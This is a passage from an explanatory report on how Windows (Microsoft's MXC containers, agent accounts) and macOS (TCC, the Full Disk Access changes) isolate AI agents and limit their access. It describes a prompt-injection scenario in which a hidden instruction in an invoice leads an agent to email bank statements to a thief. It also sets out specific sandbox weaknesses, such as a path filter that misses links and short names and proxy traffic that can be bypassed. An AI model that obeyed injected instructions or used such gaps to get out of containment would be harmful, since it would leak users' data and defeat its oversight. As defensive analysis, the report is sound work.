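Unless the developer picks a backend, MXC uses a process sandbox on every system: bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and what Microsoft calls a process container on Windows. The process container requires Windows 11 24H2, released in 2024, or later. It builds on AppContainer, which Wiesen had found unsuitable for Codex because it works only when a program's tools are known in advance. MXC lets an app write a new policy for each command, which partly solves that problem.

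Holmwood traced how the process container starts a program. MXC first registers a separate identity for the container, and Windows gives that identity almost no access. MXC then adds the rights that the policy grants. It creates the program in a suspended state, attaches the remaining restrictions and only then lets it run, so the program is restricted from its first instruction. The program does not inherit the app's environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords for online services. If the policy rules out windows and graphics, the kernel also blocks all calls to the part of Windows that draws them, which has had many security bugs.

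MXC has three ways of doing this on Windows, and Microsoft calls them tiers. They differ mostly in how they enforce the file rules:

- **BaseContainer.** MXC passes the whole policy to Windows in one call, and Windows builds the sandbox itself.
- **AppContainer with a file broker.** MXC builds the sandbox and registers the permitted folders with a Windows component, the Brokered File System, which checks each attempt to open a file.
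- **AppContainer with changed file permissions.** MXC adds an entry to the permissions of the user's own folders that lets the container in, and removes it when the program ends.

MXC uses the highest tier on this list that the computer supports. Changing permissions is the clumsiest method because a crash can leave the extra entries behind, though MXC records them and removes them the next time it starts. Changing permissions was also the usual fallback in June, since standard versions of the preview left out the file broker. BaseContainer was unfinished too, and the Windows function behind it had "Experimental" in its name. Users can't easily tell which tier an agent is running on.

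On Windows, the preview's policies also could not yet exclude particular folders or limit connections to particular sites, according to the June README, although Holmwood found code for limiting connections. By October the documentation described folder exclusion as working. BaseContainer enforces the exclusions directly, and on computers without it MXC temporarily changes the permissions of the excluded files.

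### One policy on three systems

The same policy gives different protection on different systems. On Linux, the preview started by giving the program read-only access to the entire disk, then opened or hid the folders named in the policy. With the tax policy, the script could therefore also read Ana's letters and medical records unless the developer had excluded them. It could not upload them, but it could print their contents. That output goes back to the app and into the model's prompt, and a manipulated model could then put it in an email. The default sandbox in Codex allows similarly broad read access.

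The weak point on the Mac is network filtering. Seatbelt cannot filter connections by site name, and in June a policy meant to allow a single site allowed all of them. MXC now rejects such rules, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. This is safer because developers see an error instead of relying on a rule that has no effect. But Mac developers must still choose between no internet access and full access unless they set up a proxy, a program that forwards only approved traffic. Willison pointed out in an online discussion that Anthropic's sandbox software uses the same macOS features and supports lists of approved sites.

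In the preview, MXC on Linux and macOS relied on programs to send their traffic through a proxy, and a program that didn't could connect directly. The early Codex sandbox for Windows had the same flaw. By October, MXC blocked all traffic that did not go through the proxy.

### MXC's virtual machines

MXC can also run code in virtual machines, but a developer has to request them, and Microsoft still marks the micro-VM backends as experimental. In June, Microsoft cited language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for adding micro-VMs, and recommended them for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. An agent that sorts tax papers, some from strangers, seems to fit that description.

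NanVix starts a minimal operating system and never connects it to the user's real folders. MXC copies the permitted files into a temporary folder, gives the micro-VM access to the copies, and copies the changed files back when the program ends. If the program runs out of time or crashes outright, MXC copies nothing back, and the tax folder stays unchanged. But if a sorting script stops halfway with an ordinary error, MXC still copies back the changes it had made. It also copies back the mistakes of a script that finishes but sorts the papers wrongly.

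The short start time depends on a snapshot, a saved copy of the micro-VM's memory from just after it started. The snapshot exists only on Windows, so on Linux NanVix has to start from scratch each time. Hyperlight, the other micro-VM backend, uses a snapshot for security as well as speed. It restores the saved state before each run so that nothing one script leaves in memory can affect the next.

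The preview also had a backend for Windows Sandbox, a full virtual machine included in some editions of Windows but not in Windows Home, the edition on most consumer PCs. The virtual machine has no access to the user's files and can connect only to the host computer. It is meant to be disposable, but MXC reused it for several commands in a row, so changes made by one script could persist into the next.

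Two other options use Windows features that Microsoft was still developing in June. One runs Linux containers inside a small virtual machine on Windows. The other, the isolation session, keeps the shared kernel but runs the agent under its own Windows account.

### What Microsoft promises to repair

A security boundary is a barrier that the vendor promises to fix when someone finds a way through it. In June, Microsoft did not make that promise for MXC. The README said that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and invited security researchers to help. InfoQ repeated the warning to security teams.

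The team deleted the warning on October 6, 2026. The next day Microsoft declared MXC generally available and released version 1.0 of its software kit. In notes on the project, the developer writes that no backend changed when the warning was deleted, and recommends treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not a defence against a determined attacker. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, uses MXC in its Copilot coding agent and describes the result as lighter-weight isolation without a virtual machine.

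The October announcement is worded more confidently than the June README. It states that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", and that MXC is designed to block forbidden actions regardless of how the model, its code or its tools behave. This describes the software's purpose but does not commit Microsoft to fixing every failure. Microsoft did promise that updates to version 1 will not break apps built on it. CodeReport Global advises developers not to mistake general availability for a security certification.

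Microsoft normally fixes a Windows flaw if it is severe enough and defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature. It most often releases these fixes on the second Tuesday of the month. Its list of boundaries has long included AppContainer and virtual machines. A bug in AppContainer that let an agent's script read files outside its sandbox should therefore qualify for a fix, whether or not MXC had started the script.

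Faults in MXC's own code are a less certain case. Suppose MXC translated a policy wrongly and gave the script access to a folder that the developer had excluded. AppContainer would then correctly enforce the wrong rules, and no Windows boundary would have failed. Microsoft would very likely fix such a mistake, as it issued a first round of fixes for version 1.0 on October 17. But MXC is a library that developers build into their apps, so a fix protects an agent's users only once the agent's maker includes it in an update, whereas a fix to AppContainer arrives through Windows Update. If the maker no longer updates the agent, its users would keep the faulty version.

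Little evidence exists so far on how well MXC withstands attack. Holmwood set out to document how the isolation works, not whether it holds. In October, several programmers discussing version 1.0 on the forum Hacker News distrusted the code, partly because there was so much of it and partly because they suspected a language model had written the documentation. One claimed to have escaped the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. The amount of code is a reasonable concern, since any code that enforces a policy can contain a mistake.

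### Why the defaults differ

Apple's default is stronger because each container has its own kernel, but the two companies were solving different problems. A Mac needs a virtual machine to run Linux containers at all, so Apple only had to choose between a shared machine and separate ones, which use more memory but isolate better. On Windows, MXC mainly runs Windows programs, which do not need a virtual machine. Microsoft describes process isolation as ideal for coding agents because it is fast and programmers do not want to wait.

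Speed explains only part of the choice, and compatibility is probably the bigger obstacle. If an agent runs 300 commands and each waits a tenth of a second for a micro-VM, the delays total half a minute in a job that may take an hour. But the micro-VMs in MXC run their own small operating systems instead of Windows, so they are of little use to an agent that needs the programs already on the computer. A full Windows virtual machine could run those programs, but it would need its own copies of them and much more memory.

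Agent makers have also reached different conclusions. Holmwood notes that OpenAI's Codex uses process sandboxes on Mac and Linux, while Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with a list of sites it may contact. Cowork's users get this without configuring anything, which suggests that an ordinary computer can handle a virtual machine for an agent, at least when the agent mostly reads and writes documents and brings its own tools.

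When someone installs an agent and changes nothing, Apple's and Microsoft's defaults apply only if the agent's developer has adopted the vendor's software. Android and iOS instead run every app in a process sandbox that neither the user nor the developer can switch off. This isolates apps less than a virtual machine per container would, but it protects people even when an app's developer never thought about isolation.

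A desktop system could do something similar for agents. InfoQ describes Guardian Shell, a Linux project that starts an agent under restrictions that the kernel enforces, without changes to the agent's code. The restrictions therefore don't depend on the agent's developer, but for now the user has to find Guardian Shell, install it and remember to start the agent through it.

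## Giving the agent its own identity

Desktop operating systems already put a barrier between user accounts, and it works without any help from app developers. When two people share a PC and neither is an administrator, Windows stops each of them from opening the other's private files, whatever program they use. This barrier doesn't limit an agent that runs under its user's account. An agent account is a separate account for the agent, so Windows treats the agent as another user of the same computer.

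The most direct benefit of giving the agent its own account is that its rights can differ from the user's. Files and folders on a Windows disk normally have an access control list, which specifies which accounts may open them and what each may do. The lists for Ana's letters and photographs include Ana but not the agent, so the agent cannot open them. Ana can add the agent to the list for her tax folder without changing the others. Other rules can target a single account, such as the firewall rule that blocks some of Codex's commands from using the network.

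Separate accounts also make it possible to tell the agent's actions from the person's. If a bank statement is deleted while Ana and the agent are both working under her account, Windows can record only her name. With two accounts, the records can show who deleted it, but only if someone has turned on file auditing. Windows does not log individual file deletions otherwise, and few home users know that file auditing exists.

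Ana can also withdraw the agent's access without losing her own. If she takes the agent off the tax folder's list or deletes its account, her programs and passwords keep working. Withdrawing access does not bring back anything the agent has already sent out.

The process container in MXC also has its own identity, but programs inside it still run under the user's account, and the container's identity only adds restrictions. A program running under an agent account does not have the user's identity.

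### Agent accounts and the agent workspace on Windows

Microsoft announced agent accounts in October 2025 together with Copilot Actions. An agent account is a standard account, without administrator rights, and Windows creates it only after someone turns the feature on. Microsoft compares sharing a folder with the agent to sharing one with a relative or colleague who uses the same PC. Agents that use the feature must be digitally signed by a trusted source, so Windows can block any that turn out to be malicious.

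The agent works in an agent workspace, which in the preview is a separate Windows session. Windows creates a session when someone logs on, and each session has its own desktop, windows and clipboard. Windows has long kept several sessions open at once so that family members can switch between them. The agent can therefore click through a spreadsheet on its desktop while Ana writes a letter on hers. According to Microsoft, separate sessions make it harder for an agent to imitate a window on the person's desktop, send keystrokes to the person's programs or pick up data from them. One side effect, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists as a known issue, is that Windows may warn Ana that someone else is still using the PC if she shuts it down while Copilot Actions has a conversation open.

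Microsoft said in October 2025 that the workspace relies on recognized security boundaries, which it will defend under its usual rules for security fixes. That was a firmer promise than it later made about the MXC preview.

From the start, an agent account can use every program installed for all users and open folders that all accounts share, such as public profiles. To keep a program away from the agent, someone has to install it for particular accounts only. The agent can also get read and write access to Documents and five other personal folders. Preview builds since December 2025 ask the user first by default, but one click can give the agent access to a tax folder in Documents. The agent mostly can't open the rest of the user's profile, where browsers keep saved passwords and mail programs keep their data.

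The "Experimental agentic features" switch in Settings controls all of this and is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC. A parent who turns it on to try Copilot Actions also turns it on for the children's accounts.

Microsoft describes the switch as a security feature with no AI capabilities of its own. Leaving it off is the cautious default for Copilot Actions, but it leaves another agent that could have used a separate account without one. An agent whose developer has not adopted the workspace runs under Ana's own account whether the switch is on or off.

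### The state of the feature in late 2026

Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced on November 17 that Copilot Actions and its workspace were starting to reach Windows Insiders, people who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. A day later, Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) described the workspace as a private preview. On the support page, last revised that December, Microsoft calls the feature experimental and says stricter rules for agent accounts will follow.

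In June 2026 Microsoft offered the same idea to other developers as one of the isolation options in MXC. The October release of MXC left the identity work unfinished. *Microsoft Execution Containers* says that Windows will "soon" enable Microsoft Entra, the company's cloud identity service, to help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the tools companies need to manage MXC's process containers were also not yet available. In late November, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still described Entra's role in the future tense.

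According to the same developer page, coding agents instead run in the user's own session, and Windows can tag the processes they start so that a log shows which actions were the agent's. Tagged processes still have the user's rights unless a container restricts them. Programmers would probably find a separate account awkward, since their agents constantly use the tools and settings in the programmers' own profiles.

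Agent accounts on Windows are thus available, but not on by default.

### An MXC isolation session

The isolation session is the option in MXC that uses a separate account. Holmwood traced the steps in the June preview's code. If an agent app used a session to run the script that sorts Ana's tax papers, it would go like this:

1. MXC registers the app with the Windows component that manages these sessions.
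2. Windows creates a new agent user and chooses its name.
3. MXC asks Windows to share the folders that the app has requested, in this case the tax folder and the folder for sorted copies.
4. Windows starts a session for the agent user.
5. The script runs in that session as the agent user. MXC passes its output back to the app and waits for it to finish.
6. MXC stops the session and removes the agent user.

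MXC keeps the registration from the first step because the app's other open sessions may depend on it. An app can also run several commands in one session, which suits long jobs better than creating an account for every command.

Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions. These can run scripts but lack the desktop that an agent needs to click and type. The preview also required a recent Insider version of Windows. On a PC without the necessary component, MXC returned an error.

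An account that exists for only one job leaves little for an agent to misuse in the next job, but it makes old records harder to interpret. If Ana looks into a missing bank statement a month later, the log may list an account that no longer exists. She would need the app's own records to find out which agent had used it.

### What the agent loses, and how a shared folder can give it back

Holmwood lists what Windows withholds from the new agent user by default. The agent user cannot open Ana's profile, the folder that holds her documents and her programs' data. It does not get her part of the registry, the database where Windows and other programs keep settings. It cannot decrypt the passwords and keys that Windows has encrypted for her account. It also has no copy of her access token, so it cannot present itself to Windows as Ana.

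These losses also make a separate account inconvenient. From the agent's account, Ana's PC looks newly installed. The browser has no bookmarks and is not signed in anywhere, and the mail program has no account. If the agent needs any of these, someone has to provide them again, and each addition brings the agent's rights closer to Ana's.

It isn't clear how much the agent user can do elsewhere on the PC. Holmwood found that MXC leaves the account's exact privileges to a Windows component that Microsoft had not released by June. The agent user might be an ordinary account, with access to everything that all users share, or a more restricted one.

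Shared folders are the easiest way to undo the separation. When Windows shares a folder with the agent user, it also shares everything inside. If a developer requested the whole C: drive to avoid listing individual folders, Windows would add the agent to the access control lists of Ana's letters, her programs' data and much of the system. The agent would still appear under its own name in the logs, but it would have most of the access that the separate account was meant to remove.

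MXC's developers added a filter against this, which they call an emergency mitigation in a code comment. It drops requests to share an entire drive, the Windows folder, the folder that contains all user profiles, or the main program folders. The developer gets no warning. The filter compares the text of the path, so it misses a link that leads to the same place or an old-style short name such as PROGRA~1. They add in the comment that the proper fix belongs in Windows.

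The filter's list includes the folder that holds everyone's profiles but apparently not individual profiles, such as C:\Users\Ana. Sharing Ana's folder would expose nearly all her personal files. Passwords that Windows has encrypted for her would stay unreadable, but many programs, especially programmers' tools, keep login keys in ordinary files.

### Tools that share one permission

Agents often rely on separate programs for jobs such as searching a mailbox or editing a calendar. Many of these programs are MCP servers, which agents connect to through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Windows keeps a registry of these servers and by default runs those listed under an agent account in a separate session. According to Microsoft, a server run this way cannot read the user's settings or stored credentials or control the user's open windows. It can connect to the internet and, if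 the user agrees, open the user's files.

Windows records the user's consent to file access for the host app, the program the user deals with directly, rather than for each server the app uses, so consent may cover more than the user expects. Suppose Ana's agent app uses one server to read PDFs and another to check the weather. If she gives the app access to her files so it can read PDFs, the weather server can read them too, and it has an internet connection. A separate account keeps both servers out of Ana's session, but it doesn't stop the weather server from reading the files she shared for the PDF server.

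To run this way, a server must be a Windows program in Microsoft's package format, which excludes the simpler bundles that many developers distribute. A Windows setting intended for testing lets servers that don't qualify run with fewer protections. An agent app can also start an MCP server itself without going through the Windows registry, and the server then normally gets the same rights as the app.

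### Identities issued by a cloud service

A local agent account is valid only on its own PC, so an agent that opens a document on a company server needs an identity the server can check. Entra can supply one because employers and schools already use it to manage their members' accounts. In an isolation session, Windows can give the agent either a local or an Entra identity, and it attributes everything that happens in the session to that identity.

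Holmwood writes that, for the Entra version, the June preview had the app pass Windows a short-lived token, a piece of data that proves an identity to other services. Anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires, so MXC does not store it and blacks it out in its own diagnostic output. A company can then give the agent access to one shared library and withdraw that access centrally, without disabling the employee's account.

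Home users get little from this. They normally sign in to Windows with a personal Microsoft account, which Entra does not manage. Microsoft said in October 2025 that agent identities would soon support both personal and Entra accounts, but a year later Entra support had still not arrived. Even if Microsoft finished support for personal accounts, it would work only with services that accept Microsoft's identities, and Ana's bank is unlikely to be one of them.

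### Comparison with macOS, Android and the work at NIST

On a Mac, Ana can get part of the same effect by setting it up herself. She can create a second standard account, install the agent there and put her tax papers in a folder that both accounts can open. macOS then keeps the agent out of her other documents, but she has to switch accounts to see what the agent is doing.

When a person and an agent share an account, macOS records permissions such as Full Disk Access for each app, so it does not always distinguish the agent from the app that started it. If someone starts a command-line agent from Terminal, the Mac's program for typing commands, macOS generally applies Terminal's permissions to the agent. If Ana once gave Terminal Full Disk Access to fix a problem, an agent she starts from Terminal gets that access too.

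Android builds its mandatory app sandbox on separate identities. It gives each app its own user ID at installation, using the mechanism that keeps people's files apart on other Linux systems. iOS runs all third-party apps under one system account and relies on their sandboxes to keep them apart. In both cases the identity belongs to the app. When an agent operates another app through the screen, that app usually handles the taps as if they came from the phone's owner.

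In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. In it, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. Microsoft has tried both, with lasting per-agent settings for the workspace and a temporary user for each isolation session. NIST also asks how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to link its identity to a human's, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. It proposed to test existing standards in a demonstration project and asked the public for comments. The paper focuses on organisations that run agents on their own systems, so the project's results may not suit someone who has installed an agent at home.

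### What the email provider and the bank see

Suppose Ana's agent has its own account, its own desktop and access to one folder. To send the summary to her accountant, it opens a browser that is not signed in to her email, so Ana types in her password. From then on, the email provider treats every action in that browser as hers. Her PC may record that the agent account was running the browser, but the provider records Ana as the sender.

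All three benefits of a separate identity are weaker here. The agent can do anything with the mailbox that Ana can, including searching ten years of messages or resetting her password at other sites. The accountant and the provider cannot tell whether Ana or the agent wrote an email. Ana can often revoke the agent's access by signing out its browser session in her account settings, but only if that session is separate from hers.

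A bank faces the same problem with higher stakes. If the agent pays the wrong person from a session that Ana opened, the bank's log shows a correct password and a normal payment. Ana's own log might support her version of events, but the bank has no particular reason to trust a file from her PC.

Companies also disagree about whether an agent should identify itself. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a user has the same rights as the user and does not have to identify itself. Stores have legitimate reasons to recognise agents, such as investigating fraud, but doing so also lets them block agents that compete with their own.

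### Proposals for passing on limited authority

OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, has solved part of this problem for years. Ana signs in at her email provider instead of giving the agent her password. The provider shows her what the agent is asking to do, then issues it a token for those actions only. The provider can tell which app is using the token, and Ana can cancel it without changing her password. The limits are coarse, however. Gmail can let an agent send messages without letting it read any, but the agent can send them to anyone, not just to the accountant.

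Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, distinguishes two ways to act for someone else. In impersonation, the service cannot tell the agent from the user. In delegation, the token identifies both Ana, whose authority it carries, and the agent acting for her. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the token can list that one too. Each service's operator has to support these tokens and decide how to use the agent's identity.

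Tobin South and colleagues proposed a version for AI agents in 2025. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. People could state the limits in ordinary language, and software would turn those into fixed rules that services enforce. The translation is a weak point because a model that misreads "send this to my accountant" could produce a valid credential for the wrong address.

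Websites without such a connection could at least learn that a visitor is an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which a site can check against a published key. The signature proves that the request comes from OpenAI's agent, but not that a particular customer asked for a particular purchase.

Payments need that second kind of proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If Ana is present, she signs the exact contents and price of the shopping cart. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs the conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The seller and the payment company can then compare the purchase with what she signed, and use the record as evidence if she disputes it. European payment law already requires licensed services that access a customer's bank account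 to identify themselves to the bank, so the bank can tell them apart from the customer.

OAuth is the only one of these methods that most people already use. It helps only where the service offers a suitable connection and the agent app uses it. An agent that works through the screen can bypass it by using the ordinary website. None of the methods can detect whether a hidden instruction has misled the agent. If Ana's token allows the agent to send email to any address, the provider will accept the message to the thief, correctly labelled as sent by her agent.

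## Standing access to files, apps and the screen

To sort Ana's tax papers, an agent needs access to the folder that holds them. On a desktop computer, she usually grants this as a standing permission, which lasts until she withdraws it. The agent may finish the job in an afternoon and still be able to open the folder a year later. The permission may cover one folder or nearly everything on the computer, depending partly on the choices the operating system offers.

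### How macOS asks for and stores consent

On a Mac, a program running under Ana's account does not automatically get access to all her files. Apple says that since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) also lists removable disks, other companies' cloud storage and Time Machine backups.

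Apple calls the system behind this Transparency, Consent, and Control, or TCC. When an agent first tries to open a file in Documents, TCC checks whether the user has already made a decision about that app. If not, macOS prompts the user, stores the answer in a database, and applies it from then on without prompting again. The permission covers all of Documents, so Ana cannot use it to allow access to her tax folder but block access to her medical letters. TCC is on by default, and an app's developer cannot turn it off.

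Apple protects some data more strictly. If an app tries to read the files where Mail and Messages store their contents, macOS has traditionally refused without showing a prompt. The user had to open System Settings and give the app Full Disk Access, which lifts TCC's file limits for that app. The Eclectic Light Company points out that Full Disk Access does not override ordinary file permissions. Apple warns that an app with this access can reach data from other user accounts, but that presumably also requires administrator rights.

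Users can also consent by choosing a file or folder in an app's Open dialog. This is the narrowest option, because Ana could choose just the tax folder, but the Privacy & Security settings don't show the access. Tsai, a Mac developer, cites a finding in *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access* that such access lasts until the user resets all privacy permissions with a typed command and restarts the Mac. Tsai more often has the opposite problem, where macOS asks again about apps that already have permission.

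macOS 27, released in 2026, closed a serious gap. Until then, an app with Full Disk Access could edit the consent database and so change the user's other privacy settings. Apple moved the database out of reach, according to a post that Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. The new version also blocks apps from opening data that belongs to other developers' apps, where it previously asked the user. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, warns that the refusal can look like a missing file. An agent might then report that a document does not exist when macOS has only blocked it.

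### Seeing the screen and controlling other apps

On macOS, an agent that works through the screen needs the screen recording permission to see it. In 2024 Apple added a recurring reminder that an app with this permission can capture personal information. The reminder appeared monthly at first, but an update soon made it less frequent for apps in regular use. Users could not turn it off permanently, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024).

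An agent needs Accessibility access to click and type in other apps. Apple created this permission for aids such as screen readers and voice control, but many ordinary tools also depend on it. The clipboard manager Maccy, for example, uses it only to simulate the paste shortcut, because macOS offers no narrower permission for that. In macOS 27.2 the setting is called Device Control and Data Access. This single switch lets an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to a 9to5Mac report quoted in Hackett (2026), *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*.

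An agent that can control apps can get around some limits on file access. Even if it can't read Mail's files, it can open the Mail app and read the messages in its window.

### From backup tools to Muse and Dots

A backup program has to read everything to make a complete backup. *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* (Bergmann, 2026) gives the example of Carbon Copy Cloner, which cannot copy a whole Mac without Full Disk Access. Agents have reason to ask for the same permission because their developers don't know in advance whether a user will want a receipt from Downloads, an invoice from Mail or an address from Messages, and Full Disk Access covers them all. It also spares the user a series of prompts. The Eclectic Light Company calls it the simplest first remedy when an app has trouble opening files, but warns that it can leave many apps with access they don't need.

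This permission became more dangerous in autumn 2026 as more people began using always-on agents, which keep working in the background instead of stopping after each task. The best known were Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Muse has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, but Bergmann writes that agents like it also search the documents, emails, messages and photos on a Mac, edit files and control other programs. Unlike a backup program, which handles the same data but follows fixed instructions, an always-on agent may act on a stranger's message while its user is asleep.

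On October 2, 2026, Apple announced "additional controls" for Full Disk Access on its developer news page. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) links the announcement to privacy concerns about Muse and Dots. Apple warned that some developers' use of the permission put people's browsing history, messages, emails and files at risk, and that users might not realise how much they were exposing. According to Pogorelec's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), Apple also said that more capable and autonomous agents would increase that risk.

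### The macOS 27.3 betas

Apple put the new controls into the second developer beta of macOS 27.3, released on November 16. It kept Full Disk Access but added a way to limit an app to particular folders. It also split Device Control and Data Access into two settings: Accessibility, for assistive tools, and System & App Protection Override, for other apps that control the Mac. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, a support page published the same day, describes the choices.

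| Setting | Narrow choice | Broad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Only the protected folders the user selects | All files, to read, change, delete and export |
| System & App Protection Override | Only the apps the user selects, each set to "Ask First" or "At Any Time" | Every app and window, and every keystroke |
| Accessibility | None | Allow or refuse, mainly for screen readers and voice control |

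macOS 27.3 makes it easier to give an app access to chosen folders than to the whole disk. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that apps that need Full Disk Access no longer appear in the list by themselves, and that users can no longer drag them into it. Users first have to click a plus button and find the app on the disk. The default button in the next dialog then leads to a choice of folders.

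A user who instead clicks "Bypass System Protections" has to confirm each danger with a separate red button. The first covers all the user's data, and the second covers hidden and recently deleted photos. The third reads "Browse As You on Websites", probably because a browser's files include the cookies that keep people signed in. The user can turn on Full Disk Access only after confirming these dangers, and macOS still requires a password. System & App Protection Override has five dangers to confirm. One developer counted nine clicks in all.

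Like Microsoft when it blocked Office macros, Apple kept the risky option but made it harder to reach. Microsoft's warning has no button to enable macros, whereas Mac users can still grant full access by clicking through the dialog.

The third beta, in early December, added Private Folders. When an app requests access to the folder where Mail or Messages stores its data, macOS shows how many emails or messages it contains and how old the oldest ones are. A figure such as 40,000 emails since 2014 probably means more to most people than the phrase "Full Disk Access". The prompt also includes a notice that the app will be able to read future messages, according to Neto (2026), in *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*. Network and removable disks have their own prompts.

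macOS 27.3 was still in beta on December 6, so most Mac users still have the old settings, and Apple could change the new ones before release. Nobody has yet measured whether the new settings lead people to grant less access.

The new choices also apply only to new requests. If Ana gave an agent Full Disk Access in September, the agent will keep that access after the update. To limit it to certain folders, she has to remove the app from the list and add it again. People who tried several agents before the update would benefit most from the narrower options, but macOS will not prompt them to review the access they already granted.

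### Developers' objections and Apple's answers

Makers of backup software had been very worried, since their products cannot work with access to only a few selected folders. Apple responded by letting developers of disk backup and assistive apps request an entitlement, a special right that gives new users the same setup as before macOS 27.3. According to Pogorelec, apps already known to Apple keep their old behaviour for now without an entitlement, and Apple will publish more details later. Dave Nanian, who makes the backup program SuperDuper, tested the second beta and thought his app was unaffected. Tsai could not tell whether the entitlement only removes some warnings or some functions no longer work without it.

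Automation tools have no such exemption. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints from their developers. Matt Ronge writes that the dialog "makes remote desktop apps look like malware" and that a measure meant for agents such as Muse and Dots also affects his kind of software. Maccy's developer expects more complaints and requests for help. Wojciech Kulik calls some of the warnings false and objects that developers cannot request less access, even if their app needs only a small part of what the permission allows. People may also learn to ignore the dialog if harmless tools trigger the same one as a dangerous agent.

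Other objections concern the narrow options themselves. In the second beta, an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones it could access, so its developer had to write instructions on what to select and the user had to find the right settings. Private Folders seems to answer part of this complaint. Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that apps can now request specific sensitive folders.

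Tsai also wants a read-only option. When Ana shares her tax folder, the agent can delete the original bank statements as well as read them. A developer who uses Microsoft's MXC can make a folder read-only, but a Mac user cannot do this in these settings. If an agent makes mistakes, the lack of a read-only option may matter as much as the number of folders it can access.

Consent records can also fail. Tsai's customers report apps that never appear in the settings after the user adds them. A typed command sometimes repairs the list, but in the worst cases the user has to turn off one of the Mac's core protections, set every permission again or reinstall macOS. A user facing these repairs may well accept whatever makes the app work.

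The second beta also introduced a blue indicator in the menu bar that appears while one app controls another. This could alert Ana if an agent started using Mail unexpectedly. But the indicator stays on all day for people who use window managers or similar tools. The writer John Gruber, who otherwise praised the new settings, said a permanent indicator would make him more likely to miss an app that was misusing its access. Users can hide the indicator only with an undocumented command.

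Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, notes that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access but does not go through the same permission steps or appear in the Full Disk Access list. Viticci has some sympathy for the argument that warnings about rival agents are convenient for Apple. Apple makes the operating system and can build protections into Siri that it cannot check in other companies' agents, but these protections do not make Siri immune to prompt injection.

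Viticci still supports the change and thinks it may help rival agents. People who do not trust Meta or OpenAI with the whole disk could give those companies' agents access to one folder instead of refusing to install them. This depends on whether the companies make their agents work properly with limited access.

### Personal folders on Windows

Windows has nothing like TCC for ordinary desktop programs. An agent that Ana installs and runs under her own account can normally open Documents and record the screen without a permission prompt. The privacy switches for Documents and Pictures mainly affect apps in Microsoft's newer package format. Controlled folder access, a defence against ransomware, stops unfamiliar programs from changing files in protected folders, but it is off by default and does not stop them from reading those files.

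Microsoft has stricter rules for agents that use the agent workspace, where they run under their own accounts. The rules cover six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, in November 2025, turning on the experimental feature also let agents read and change files in all six. The only way to block this access was to turn the feature off.

Microsoft changed this within a month. In preview builds since December 2025, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests these folders. Each agent also has a settings page with three options, "Allow Always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow", so Ana can give one agent access to her files and refuse another. This clearly improves on the first version, which didn't require separate consent for file access.

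The choice still covers the six folders as a group. Ana cannot allow Documents but refuse Pictures, or allow only the tax folder. One of Microsoft's own principles is that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". "Allow Always" applies to one agent at a time but otherwise meets none of these criteria.

She could get closer to that principle with some effort. If she chose "Never allow" and put copies of the tax papers in a public folder, the agent could open them, because agent accounts have access to folders that all users share. The originals would be safe from the agent's mistakes, but everyone else with an account on the PC could read the copies.

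By default, a Mac protects personal folders from more agents than Windows does, because TCC does not depend on the agent's developer. An agent in the Windows workspace has the advantage of a separate account, which keeps it out of most of Ana's other data.

### Why one folder and one app can be enough

Suppose Ana uses the macOS 27.3 beta and follows Apple's advice. She denies her agent Full Disk Access and gives it access only to Documents. She selects only Mail under System & App Protection Override and sets it to "Ask First". The agent cannot open her photographs or read her messages, and it has no permission to control her browser.

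The Documents folder may still hold most of what a thief would want. Many people use it for everything they have not filed elsewhere, such as passport scans, contracts, medical letters and perhaps a list of passwords. macOS treats all of this as one folder. Permission to access it is technically much narrower than Full Disk Access, but the difference may be small for someone who keeps all their important papers there.

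Moving the tax papers to a separate folder and sharing only that folder would reduce the damage. It would not stop the hidden instruction in the invoice, because the agent still needs permission to read the bank statements and send an email, which together are enough to leak the statements.

"Ask First" offers little help here. According to Apple, it makes the agent ask before it controls an app. Ana has just told the agent to send an email, so she expects the question and will probably say yes. Her answer allows the agent to use Mail, and Apple describes no separate check of the recipient or the attachments. The same approval could therefore cover both the email to the accountant and one to the thief.

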